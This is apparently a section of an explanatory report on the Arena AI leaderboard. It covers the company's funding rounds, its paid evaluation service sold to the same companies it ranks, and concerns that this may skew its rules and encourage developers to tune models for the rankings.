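This test gives models realistic requests under identical conditions, which the Alignment Index cannot do. However, it leaves out the conversation that would follow with a real user. Arena calls it a preview and plans to test closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini next.

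### Selling evaluations to the companies in the ranking

Offering agents for free is expensive, and Arena covers the cost with outside investment and income from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells analyses based on users' feedback to AI developers and other businesses. In January 2026, Arena announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Its annualized revenue, meaning the current rate of sales extended over a year, was then $30 million. By June it had reached $100 million, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. HELM, the university project, entered maintenance mode, also in June.

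In October, Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena says tens of millions of people visit its site each month.

Arena's customers include the companies it ranks, a concern TechCrunch raises in the headline *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Arena says its neutrality is structural. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) gives the fuller argument that buyers need an independent comparison, so accepting even a nine-figure payment for first place would destroy what makes the company valuable.

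This is a convincing argument against selling ranks outright, but a conflict of interest can also affect the rules. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that customers pay by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, so Arena earns more when companies test more. Arena did not adopt the limit on private versions that the 2025 audit recommended, and a strict limit would now probably cost it money. That doesn't prove money was the reason, because Arena already allowed private testing in March 2024, a year and a half before it launched the service.

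The service may also make the rankings less informative even if everyone follows the rules. It gives customers a breakdown of how their models perform in areas such as coding and instruction following, which helps them improve the models but also shows them what Arena's users prefer. Sacra's *Arena incentives degrade ecological validity* warns that developers have a growing incentive to tune unreleased models for the Arena, and that these models could perform better there than in a company's real work.

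Outsiders have limited means of checking the new rankings. The 2025 audit examined votes on chat answers and predates both agent indexes. Arena released its ranking software and leaderboard history before it published any agent ranking. To test the Alignment Index, independent researchers would need a sample of the sessions with Arena's labels, so they could label the sessions themselves and count the disagreements.
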